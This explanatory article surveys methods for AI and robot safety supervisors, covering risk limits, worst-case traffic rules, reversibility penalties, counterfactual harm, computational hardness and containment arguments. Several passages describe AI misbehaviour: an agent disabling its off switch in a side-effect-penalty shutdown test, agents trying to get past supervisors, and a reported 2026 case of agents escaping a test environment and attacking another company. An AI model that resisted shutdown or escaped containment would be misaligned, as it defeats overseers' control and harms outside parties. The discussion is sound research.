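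Jansen and colleagues tested their supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, where damage means being caught by a ghost. In a small maze with one ghost, a learning agent won 4% of its training games without the supervisor and 84% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the supervisor, although the supervisor raised its average score from −129 to 340. The supervisor looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

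A little tolerance can also help the agent learn. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flies among buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of blowing it off course. The supervisor limits the risk of a crash within 20 steps. With a limit of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With limits of 3% and 5%, it learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unsupervised drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward with these limits than with a limit of zero or no supervisor.

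### Small risks add up

Even if a supervisor limits the risk of each action, the risk accumulates over the whole journey. Suppose it lets the agent take a new 0.1% risk of damage at every step, the same risk as accelerating towards the gate. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without damage is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the chance of damage is about 63%. Guarantees for probabilistic supervisors therefore usually cover only a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

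*RECREG* (2026) bounds the total risk by adding up the tolerances of all the steps. By this rule, designers who want at most 1% over 1,000 steps can allow only 0.001% per step. At 0.1% per step, the sum reaches 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The supervisor could track the risk already taken and become strict once the agent has used up its allowance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers this in a small example with a risk limit of 10% over four steps, in which the agent can take the risky action B only once without exceeding the limit. The article instead favours allowing B whenever the agent could still meet the limit by being careful afterwards, because tracking past risk penalises the agent for risks that turned out well. It acknowledges that the supervisor then allows B at every step, so an agent that always takes B exceeds the limit.

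*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are transition models with probabilities. It proves that with a limit of zero, one supervisor is both safe and maximally permissive. For any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, it constructs a five-state model in which no supervisor is both, so the problem is not only one of bookkeeping.

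The example amounts to a coin toss that puts the agent in one room on heads and another on tails. Each room offers a harmless action and one that certainly causes damage, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. An agent that would choose damage in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both exceeds the limit because it is certain to cause damage. If the coin comes up heads and the agent proposes the damaging action, whether the supervisor should block it depends on what the agent would have done after tails, which the supervisor never sees.

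The supervisor has to assume something about the room that the agent didn't enter. If it assumes that the agent would have been careful there, it lets the agent cause damage in both rooms. If it assumes that the agent would have been careless, it blocks agents that were within the limit. It can also decide in advance to permit the damaging action only after heads. This is safe, but permitting it only after tails would be just as good, so there is no longer a single best supervisor.

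Heck and colleagues also measured how far supervisors miss their risk limits. In one test, a reckless delivery drone had a 24% probability of crashing without a supervisor, and the limit was 20%. A supervisor with a threshold on each action allowed every choice, so the risk stayed at 24%. A zero-risk supervisor prevented every crash but allowed only 21% of the drone's choices. The supervisor that Heck and colleagues built from records of the drone's behaviour reduced the crash probability to exactly 20% and allowed 66% of its choices. Like the others, it needed a complete and correct transition model.

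### What other road users may be expected to do

Traffic engineers take another route. They keep the worst-case calculation but shorten the list of events that it must withstand. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, puts bounds on what other road users may do and demands safety against everything within the bounds. For a car following another, it requires a gap of at least

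$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula supposes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, may accelerate by up to $a$ in the meantime, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

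Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². If the front car can brake at no more than 10 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 61.5 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the rear car would need 81.5 metres, which is 20 metres more.

Similar rules cover cutting in, right of way and places where a parked car may hide a pedestrian. No collisions would occur if all road users followed these rules and the assumed bounds held, but an automated car that follows every rule can still be in a crash if somebody exceeds the bounds.

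The standard IEEE 2846 gives the bounds some of the authority they need. IEEE (2022), the engineering association that publishes the standard, defined reasonably foreseeable behaviour in a draft as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard lists the quantities that a safety model has to bound in a set of common traffic situations. When a vehicle follows another, the model has to bound how hard the vehicle in front may brake. At a crossing, the quantities include how fast a pedestrian moves and how quickly the pedestrian may change direction.

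Choosing the numbers is a separate decision. IEEE's overview of the draft mentions one that a regulator had already set, a German rule that allows an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The maximum pedestrian speeds it collects range from 1.8 metres per second for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 for a person running across an intersection. If a car needs two seconds to clear a stretch of road, it can ignore anyone more than 3.6 metres from its path under the lower figure, but under the higher one it must consider everyone within about 25 metres, which on a city street means nearly everyone in sight.

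According to IEEE's page for the standard, the 2022 edition is still current, together with an amendment, 2846a-2025, that adds lane changes and more types of road user. In May 2026 the amendment was on sale as an approved draft, and IEEE (2026) planned to issue it formally that summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing the numbers.

IEEE's working group says the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system. In May 2026 the group's eight voting members were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and government agencies occasionally attended as observers. So firms that build or supply such cars make much of the judgement about what a car must withstand, which is a reason to publish the numbers.

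### The robot that may not move

A person who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second can be anywhere within 15 metres after ten seconds, an area of about 700 square metres. With a few people nearby, these areas soon cover a whole public square. Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, points out that every path the robot could take eventually passes through a place where somebody might be, so every state is an inevitable collision state. Standing still doesn't help, since a person could walk into the robot. A supervisor that requires a guarantee against everything people might do can't approve any action. In practice the robot stops and stays where it is, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

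Defenders of the worst-case approach can reply that the alternatives rely on probabilities nobody knows well, because the events that matter most are rare and there is little data on them. Probabilities also mean little against an opponent who deliberately picks the worst moment. A worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities, and it holds over any number of steps because a risk of zero stays zero. It also exposes design faults that a tolerance would hide. A supervisor with a tolerance of 5% per rollout would have accepted the release mechanism in which incidents overtake 2% of rollouts, and nobody would have had a reason to add the publish command that removed the risk.

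The case for weaker rules starts with the harm that doing nothing can cause. A robot that never moves delivers no medicine, and a stationary car on a motorway is a danger. People also do make way for robots, as they probably did for the museum guides, so a robot will hardly ever face the situation in a model where everyone might rush at it. The strongest argument is that worst-case models rest on assumptions too. In the example, the attendant may leave the gate closed but can't push a lorry into the car's path. Every worst-case model leaves out some possible events, so whoever builds one has already decided which risks to accept. A published tolerance or list of assumptions lets other people check that decision.

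Fraichard accepts that a guarantee against all collisions is impossible among people, but he wants more than a reduced risk. His motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." He describes a weaker guarantee, passive motion safety, under which the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can stop within a second has to consider only where people could get to in that second, which is within 1.5 metres of where they are now. If everything that moves followed the same rule, there would be no collisions.

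That is a large improvement over a robot that must consider the whole square, though in a tight crowd the robot will still be stopped much of the time. The rule also suits some machines better than others, because it treats a stopped machine as harmless, which is not true on a motorway.

There is no good reason to accept the 2% for the release agent, because it loses little by waiting and one additional command let it do useful work under the worst-case rule. By contrast, no change to the design of the robot in the crowd will make the people around it controllable. Its designers have to assume something about how those people behave, and they should be able to say what happens to a person who behaves otherwise.

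## How unavoidable harm differs from irreversible, risky and blameworthy actions

An action can be irreversible, risky or blameworthy and still leave a way to avoid harm. Harm can also become unavoidable through blameless, reversible steps. A supervisor that judges actions by whether they are irreversible, risky or blameworthy will therefore block some harmless actions and miss some hazardous ones.

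### Actions that nobody can undo

Breaking eggs for an omelette is irreversible, but it does no harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) contrast the eggs with a vase that stands in an agent's shortest path in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Both breakages are permanent, so an agent can't tell from permanence alone which one to avoid.

In the example of the car and the wall, almost every action is irreversible because the car has no reverse gear. Of the 106 actions in the safe states, 96 are irreversible, and the other ten leave a stationary car where it is. Only 26 of the irreversible actions are hazardous. A supervisor that blocked all irreversible actions would never let a parked car leave or a moving car brake.

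Conversely, a reversible action can make harm unavoidable if undoing it takes too long. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and needs one of them. A stopped pump takes ten minutes to restart, and without cooling the plant overheats in five. An operator can undo either shutdown, but if both pumps stop together, the plant will overheat before either can restart. An action isn't hazardous if the system can return to safety before the damage occurs, because returning is itself a way to avoid harm.

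*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) argues that reversibility alone is not always enough to judge whether an action is safe, and adds a budget for the cost of undoing the action. If no acceptable budget is enough to undo it, the agent can ask a human before acting. With time as the cost, a five-minute budget would flag shutting down the second pump, but it would also flag shutting down the first, even though that is harmless while the other pump runs.

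Software agents raise the same problem. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort these agents' tools into five classes by how fully someone could restore the earlier state. Under their default rule, a human must approve every call unless it changes nothing or the agent can reverse it exactly. In a replay of 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, a version of this rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. *POLAR* (2026), which scores how far an agent's calls can be reversed, gives zero to any call marked as having an external side effect, so sending a lunch invitation and leaking a password would both score zero if marked that way.

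Waghmare and Sufi also point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Undoing an action can be harmful too. In one of their tests, an agent creates a database table, somebody else adds a row to it, and the agent then undoes its step by deleting the table. This returns the database to its original state but deletes the other person's row.

### Counting lost options

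Researchers measure reversibility partly because it doesn't require a list of damage states. Krakovna and colleagues reduce the agent's reward in proportion to the options that it has closed off:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\; 0\big).$$

In this measure, called relative reachability, $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state, $S$ is the state space, and $R(s;x)$ measures from 0 to 1 how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so it penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

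The choice of baseline affects what an agent has reason to do. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a conveyor-belt restaurant has a reason to take a dish of sushi off the belt before a customer eats it, because nobody can restore eaten sushi. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, then follow both cases forward to catch delayed effects.

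The car example shows that the number of options lost can be a poor measure of harm. Let $R$ be 1 if the car can reach a state at all and 0 if it can't. A car parked against the wall can reach only one uncrashed state, the one it is in. A car at distance 2 and speed 3 is certain to crash, but it can reach two uncrashed states, its current one and distance 0 at speed 2. Measured against the car at distance 5 and speed 2, the parked car has therefore lost slightly more options than the car that is certain to crash.

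Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could still collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. In tests on small grids, as few as five randomly generated goals produced cautious behaviour. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that prevents its own shutdown gains options.

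However, the one-step comparison failed in the shutdown test. The agent had two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so waiting looked almost as good as acting immediately. For example, if an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, and future points are discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points and waiting one step first is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would give 250. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating both choices for several steps, which brings back the need to look ahead.

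Osogami (2025) adds in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that such measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require observing the state. The measures are most useful for harms that the designers didn't think of. For harms the designers listed, the supervisor can check directly whether a way to avoid them remains.

### Hazards in safety engineering

Safety engineers use "hazard" in a wider sense. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A toxic release from a chemical plant is a hazard even when the wind carries the gas away from the town, because the designers can influence the release but not the wind.

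This resembles the worst-case version of the criterion, but Leveson and Thomas's other examples show the difference. One hazard on their list is two aircraft coming closer than the minimum separation. The pilots can usually still turn away, and Leveson and Thomas require that somebody detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. This requirement would be pointless if a collision were already unavoidable.

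Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines a hazardous state still more broadly, as one for which "there are conditions under which a loss can occur". If the driver's choices count as conditions, this covers all 50 states of the car, because a driver can always speed up and hit the wall. The handbook avoids such results by counting something as a hazard only if the designers want to prevent it altogether. Under this rule, flight is not a hazard even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because aircraft are designed to fly.

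So a hazard in this sense is partly a design decision, whereas unavoidability follows from the model and the list of damage states. The wider notion is useful in practice because the separation rule gives pilots time to react, while a maximally permissive supervisor leaves no such margin. Designers can combine the two by listing a breach of the separation rule as a damage state, much as the designers of the welding cell did with an operator near the active welder. The supervisor then intervenes before the aircraft lose the ability to keep their distance, but it also blocks more manoeuvres.

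### Safe but stuck

Without reverse gear, the car in the dead-end alley can stay safe by stopping, but it can never leave. *The region of inevitable collision* describes this as more like being trapped. A supervisor that checks only whether harm is unavoidable would let the car turn into the alley, and then no intervention could get it to its destination.

Engineers therefore add the nonblocking requirement of supervisory control, which makes the supervisor also forbid the turn into the alley. Two robots are stuck in the same way when they meet in a corridor and each waits for the other to move. At the 2011 Robotics: Science and Systems workshop *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots*, Andrew Dobson, Athanasios Krontiris and Kostas Bekris compared methods for coordinating robots without collisions and treated guarantees against deadlock as a separate criterion.

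Designers could instead count an unfinished task as damage. Leveson and Thomas allow this, since their examples of losses include a failed mission and their examples of hazards include a drone that doesn't complete its surveillance. An unfinished task with a deadline also fits the criterion, because "not at the destination by noon" is a condition on states and turning into the alley makes it unavoidable.

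But suppose roadworks delay the car so much that it can no longer arrive by noon. Every state it could be in is then irrecoverable, so every action is hazardous, and the supervisor has no basis for choosing a late arrival over a crash. Keeping completion as a second demand that ranks below safety avoids this problem.

### When harm is already unavoidable

The same problem arises whenever a system gets into an irrecoverable state, whether through bad luck, a wrong model or a mistake made before the supervisor was switched on. For example, when the car is at distance 1 and speed 3, it hits the wall at speed 2 if the driver brakes, 3 if the driver holds the speed and 4 if the driver accelerates. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so it is four times as great if the driver accelerates as if the driver brakes. But all three actions are hazardous, so the criterion can't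 be used to choose between them.

When harm is unavoidable, the obvious response is to minimise it. This requires ranking harms as well as listing them, and a ranking is easier to agree on for a car than for a computer. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a routine software update from a vendor's official server. Attackers have compromised the server, and the update makes the computer part of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The agent could disconnect the computer, roll back the update, or wipe the disk and reinstall everything.

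To find out what people want in such cases, the researchers collected ratings of 1,130 pairs of recovery plans. On average, people preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But for the 130 pairs that two people rated independently, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Someone must therefore decide whose ranking a supervisor should use to minimise damage.

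The botnet case also shows that an action can be hazardous without being blameworthy. Installing the update led to the harm, but the update was signed with a stolen certificate, and every step looked safe to the agent. The action was a hazard but not a foreseeable one, so it would be odd to blame the agent or its supervisor.

A second reply is to guarantee something weaker, such as the passive motion safety that Fraichard recommends for robots among people. In the criterion, the designers replace the damage state "collision" with "collision while the robot is moving" and recalculate the irrecoverable states. Fraichard and Sara Bouraine built this into PassAvoid, a collision-avoidance method for robots whose sensors cover only part of their surroundings. At each step, it chooses a control that keeps the robot in states that are safe by the weaker definition.

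Under the new definition, the supervisor can tell good actions from bad ones even in a crowd where every state was irrecoverable by the old definition. But some states are irrecoverable under the new definition too. If somebody runs faster than the model allows and reaches the robot before it can stop, the supervisor again has no guidance.

### Compared with what would have happened otherwise

A third reply is to ask how much of the harm the agent caused. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it.

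They define harm as how much worse off someone is than if the agent had taken a default action, which in this example is no treatment. The choice of default can change whether an action counts as harmful. A doctor who withholds treatment harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but if the default is treatment 1, the same doctor harms the 30% of patients who would have died untreated and whom treatment 1 would have cured.

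*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) applies the idea to agents that learn to drive. A common training method increases the penalty for breaking a safety limit until the agent stops breaking it. If the agent sometimes starts in a state where it can't avoid breaking the limit, the penalty keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. To avoid this, designers often start training only from easy states, but then the agent rarely practises at the edge of the safe set.

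Vaskov and colleagues penalise only the violation that a default policy, such as braking, would not have caused. Leaving out the discounting of later violations, the harm from a given state is the average over random events of

$$\max\big(0,\; v_{\text{agent}} - \max(0,\, v_{\text{default}})\big),$$

where $v$ is the largest violation from then on, and a negative $v$ means that the limit holds with room to spare. The inner maximum means that the agent doesn't have to keep a wider margin than the default would. Both policies face the same random events, such as the same patch of slippery road.

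The car at distance 5 and speed 2 shows how this comparison assigns blame. The agent accelerates, then brakes as hard as it can and still hits the wall. Braking from the start would have stopped the car at distance 4, so the whole crash counts as harm when measured from that first state. One step later, at distance 2 and speed 3, the default of braking would also have led to a crash, so the agent's braking from there on adds no harm.

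The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, a rover drives round a U-shaped corridor with unknown grip, and its default is to brake fully while steering towards the centre. In the other, a lorry has to park a trailer, and its default is to brake while holding the wheels at their current angle. The trained agents started from 20,000 random states in each simulation. In half of the rover's starting states and 22% of the lorry's, the default could not avoid a violation. The table gives the probability that an agent caused harm.

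| Training method | Rover | Lorry with trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the amount of harm | 5% | 11% |
| Limit on the probability of harm | 2% | 17% |
| Eight other methods | 3–10% | 14–23% |

A different version of the method came first in each of the two simulations. Vaskov and colleagues say the second version did worse with the lorry because, once a collision is unavoidable, only braking at exactly the maximum counts as harmless, and a learning agent that varies its actions at random seldom brakes that hard. The extra calculations lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the lorry. The study used the comparison to train agents and did not test it against a supervisor that blocks actions.

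Now suppose the default is itself harmful. A car is driving on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind, and the default is to brake to a stop. The agent brakes hard for no reason and the lorry hits the car. The default would have caused the same collision, so the agent's harm is zero, even though it could have driven on. By the criterion, the braking is hazardous because harm was avoidable before it and unavoidable after it.

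The best default would be a policy that avoids damage whenever any policy can, and otherwise keeps it as small as possible. With that default, any damage after a safe state would count as harm, as it does under the criterion, and the comparison could still guide choices in irrecoverable states. But finding that policy takes at least as much calculation as finding the safe set, and a simple default like braking avoids that calculation. The defaults in the study fell short of this ideal, and the trained agents sometimes avoided a violation where the default would not have.

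Outside a simulator, nobody can replay the same events with a different action. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), whose *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers medical treatment among other things, point out that the data include each patient's outcome only for the treatment given. The proportion of patients harmed depends on how closely a patient's outcomes under two treatments are related, which nobody can determine from such data. Li, Wu and Shi recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values for the strength of that relationship.

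### Harm without a decisive step

The comparison traced the crash to one acceleration. If the line between damage and no damage is sharp, there is always such a step, because a system that starts in the safe set and ends in damage must have left the safe set at some point. Osogami warns that a sequence of individually acceptable actions can gradually lead to an unsafe state. With a sharp line and a correct model, the supervisor can prevent this by allowing the early steps and blocking the one that would remove the last way to avoid damage, just as Dijkstra's banker's algorithm blocks the second request for memory.

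The hard case is harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a waterworks draws water from a lake, and each day's withdrawal adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the fish die out. After 300 days the chance is 30%, but no single withdrawal made the loss unavoidable, and none was worse than the others. If a supervisor compares each withdrawal with doing nothing that day and tolerates an added risk of up to 1 percentage point, it approves all 300.

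Designers can set a limit themselves, such as capping the total risk at 5%, so that the supervisor blocks the 51st withdrawal. The cap works as a stopping rule, but it doesn't identify which withdrawal is to blame, because the 51st would have done no more harm than the first.

Osogami proposes a cruder limit that doesn't require observing the state. An agent may take $T$ steps on its own once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ steps carry very low risk, and after that a human must supervise it. He accepts that the number of steps is not a direct measure of risk. At the lake, the count would restart after each human check, so the limit would protect the fish only if the human looked at total withdrawals since the first day, not just the latest batch.

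## Why the exact calculation becomes infeasible in large state spaces

Calculating the safe set is quick if a computer can store every state and transition. The simple procedure re-examines every state in every round, but a better version handles each transition only once. For each state, it keeps a count of the actions not yet known to be hazardous. When it finds that a state is irrecoverable, it looks up the transitions leading into that state and lowers the counts of the states they start from. A state whose count reaches zero is also irrecoverable. The car-and-wall example has 50 states and 130 transitions, so the calculation takes almost no time.

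According to *Parameterized complexity of games with monotonically ordered ω-regular objectives* (2017), the running time grows in proportion to the number of states plus the number of transitions, even if an adversary chooses some of the transitions. Requiring that the system can always finish its task takes more computation. Gu and Zhu's calculation for the software-release agent alternates between two kinds of removal, and its running time can grow with the square of the number of states.

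The exact calculation becomes infeasible because there are too many states. A plant with 60 valves, each open or closed, has $2^{60}$ states, or about $10^{18}$. A computer that handled a billion states per second would need 36 years to go through them once, and one more valve would double that time. Continuous quantities increase the number of states even faster. If engineers divide each of six quantities into 100 values, they get $10^{12}$ grid cells, and a seventh quantity multiplies that number by 100.

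The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of parts in a system. Gu and Zhu's repaired release agent has 32 reachable states. A description of ten such agents working independently is only ten times as long, but the agents have $32^{10}$ joint states, or about $10^{15}$.

### Short descriptions of very large systems

A better algorithm might avoid visiting every state, but complexity theory limits how much this can help. The relevant theorems assume that the system is given as a compact description instead of a list of states. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) describes the system as an electronic circuit, whose state is the content of its memory bits. The controller sets some inputs and the environment sets the others, and the controller must keep an error bit at zero forever.

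When the agent is alone in a deterministic world, deciding whether it can avoid damage forever is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computer takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in PSPACE and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE.

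The problem is in PSPACE because checking a plan takes little memory. With 60 yes-or-no facts, a program can follow the plan while storing only the current state and a step counter. If $2^{60}$ steps pass without damage, some state must have occurred twice, and the agent can repeat that loop forever. The counter needs only 61 bits. The program could find the plan by guessing each action correctly, and Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that a systematic search can replace such guesses while at most squaring the memory needed. The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, because the 60 facts could be the memory of a computer on which the environment runs a program, with damage occurring if the program gives a particular answer.

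Against an adversary, the agent needs a reply to everything the adversary might do, rather than a single plan. The problem then becomes complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This follows from a 1981 theorem on alternating moves by Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer. The same result applies to chance events if the designers tolerate no risk.

When there is an adversary, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so provably no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time on all inputs. For a lone agent, the same conclusion depends on the assumption, shared by nearly all researchers, that PSPACE contains problems with no polynomial-time solution.

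As with a lone agent, supervisory control with many components only requires a search for a chain of uncontrollable events that leads to damage. But the chain goes through the joint states of many automata running side by side. Peyman Gohari and Murray Wonham showed in 2000 that designing a supervisor for such a system is NP-hard, which makes a polynomial-time method very unlikely. Kurt Rohloff and Stéphane Lafortune showed in 2005 that many supervision problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete.

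These theorems are about the hardest descriptions of a given length, and many real systems are easier. Brenguier and colleagues represent sets of states by binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, instead of listing the states. Suppose damage occurs whenever at least one of 60 alarms is on. Every state but one is then a damage state, yet a flowchart with only 60 questions describes the set. The first question is whether alarm 1 is on, the next, if it is off, is whether alarm 2 is on, and so on. The procedure can work directly on such flowcharts. For some sets, however, every such flowchart is exponentially large, and engineers often don't discover this until the computation runs out of memory.

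### The value equation for continuous systems

For systems that move continuously, control engineers calculate a score for each state instead of a list of safe states. The method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It starts from a margin $\ell(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in damage states. The safety value function $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin that the system will have between time $t$ and a final time $T$ if the agent does its best to keep the margin large and the surroundings do their worst. It satisfies

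$$\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_a\min_e\, \nabla V\cdot f(x,a,e)\Big\}=0, \qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x).$$

Here $a$ and $e$ are again the choices of the agent and the surroundings, but $f$ is now the speed and direction of the state's change. At each moment, either the system is as close to damage as it will ever get, and the score equals the present margin, or it will get closer later, and the score stays constant as long as both sides choose optimally. A state is safe up to time $T$ if its score is not negative.

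For a car that can brake at a rate $b$, at distance $d$ from a pedestrian and with speed $v$, the solution over a long enough period is

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Full braking reduces the distance and the stopping distance by equal amounts, so the score stays constant. Weaker braking lowers the score. The car from the opening example, 10 metres from a pedestrian at 50 km/h, scores about −2.1, because it would travel 2.1 metres too far even under full braking. At 15 metres it would score about 2.9.

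Few systems have a solution that can be written as a short formula, so the usual method computes the score on a grid, working backwards from the final time. With 100 points per dimension and four bytes per score, a five-dimensional grid takes 40 gigabytes, a six-dimensional one 4 terabytes and a seven-dimensional one 400 terabytes, and the solver has to update the whole grid many times. Grids are therefore practical only up to about five or six dimensions. Describing a drone's position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate takes twelve dimensions, which would require a grid of $10^{24}$ cells.

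In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) acknowledge that many numerical tools with formal guarantees did not scale to such systems, and list several kinds of machine learning that researchers have used instead. One of these was DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021. It trains a neural network, without a grid, until the network's output roughly satisfies the value equation at randomly chosen points. Its examples had nine and ten dimensions.

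A network can roughly satisfy the equation at many points and still give wrong scores between them. In 2023, Albert Lin and Bansal added a check that runs simulations from random states, measures how much too high the network's scores are, and shrinks the network's safe set accordingly. With high confidence, all but a small fraction of the states in the corrected set are safe. This guarantee is useful for a drone in random gusts of wind, but much weaker against anyone who can look for the exceptions.

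### Can any program recognise every harmful program?

In a finite system, the exact calculation would at least finish eventually. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that for a sufficiently general AI system no such calculation exists, however much time is available. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine is a program $R$ that receives the state of the world, $D$, as its input and acts on the world according to its output.
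2. Containing the machine means preventing it from acting whenever running $R$ on $D$ would harm people, and allowing it to act otherwise.
3. This takes a checking program that always finishes and correctly answers, for every program and every input, whether harm will follow.
4. Take any program $T$ with any input $I$, and build a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can harm nobody, and then carries out an explicitly harmful routine. The new program does harm exactly if $T$ eventually stops.
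5. The checking program could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so the checking program cannot exist.
6. A superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, so containing it would require the impossible checking program.

Steps 3 to 5 are sound. They are an instance of Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The conclusion about superintelligence depends on steps 2 and 6, which are open to challenge.

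*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, disputes step 6. It argues that engineers have to judge particular programs, not all possible ones, and that a particular case can be settled even when no method settles every case. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, has a proof, although no method settles every mathematical statement. The paper adds that designers can build a machine not to run every program it could run in principle. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI uncontainable, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

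Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. The theorem doesn't support this assumption about what hard problems require. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the same impossibility result but recommend building AI systems from operations already proven safe instead of trying to check an arbitrary system afterwards.

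### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

Step 2 matters more for a safety supervisor because it requires the supervisor to let every harmless program run. A supervisor that drops this requirement can refuse any program it cannot prove safe. If its proofs are correct, it will never approve a harmful program, but it will refuse some harmless ones.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines how much computation an exact answer requires. Anyone can confirm that a program performs a forbidden operation by running it until it does, but no finite run can confirm that it never will. Consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Test runs of up to a million steps find no violation,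 but nobody can certify that the program is safe.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given supervisor will fail to approve. The program searches for the supervisor's proof that it is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A supervisor that never approves an unsafe program therefore can't approve this one, so the program is safe because it searches forever and does nothing else. It is only slightly longer than the supervisor's own checking program. An adversary gains nothing by submitting it, though, since the supervisor blocks only a useless program.

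Supervisors of this kind are in everyday use. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system accepts small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a safety proof, and the receiver only has to check it.

The better such a supervisor's proofs are, the fewer harmless programs it refuses. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, a crude check that admits only models without any forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods settled 98.2% of 483,641 short programs without a mistake. These results fit CSER's argument that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, though an agent trying to get past its supervisor might make that effort.

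Passing tests cannot replace a proof. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) discuss an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Kang and Kim prove that adding a machine-learning system that suggests promising attacks doesn't remove the undecidability, however good its suggestions are. Such a system helps testers find weaknesses sooner, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

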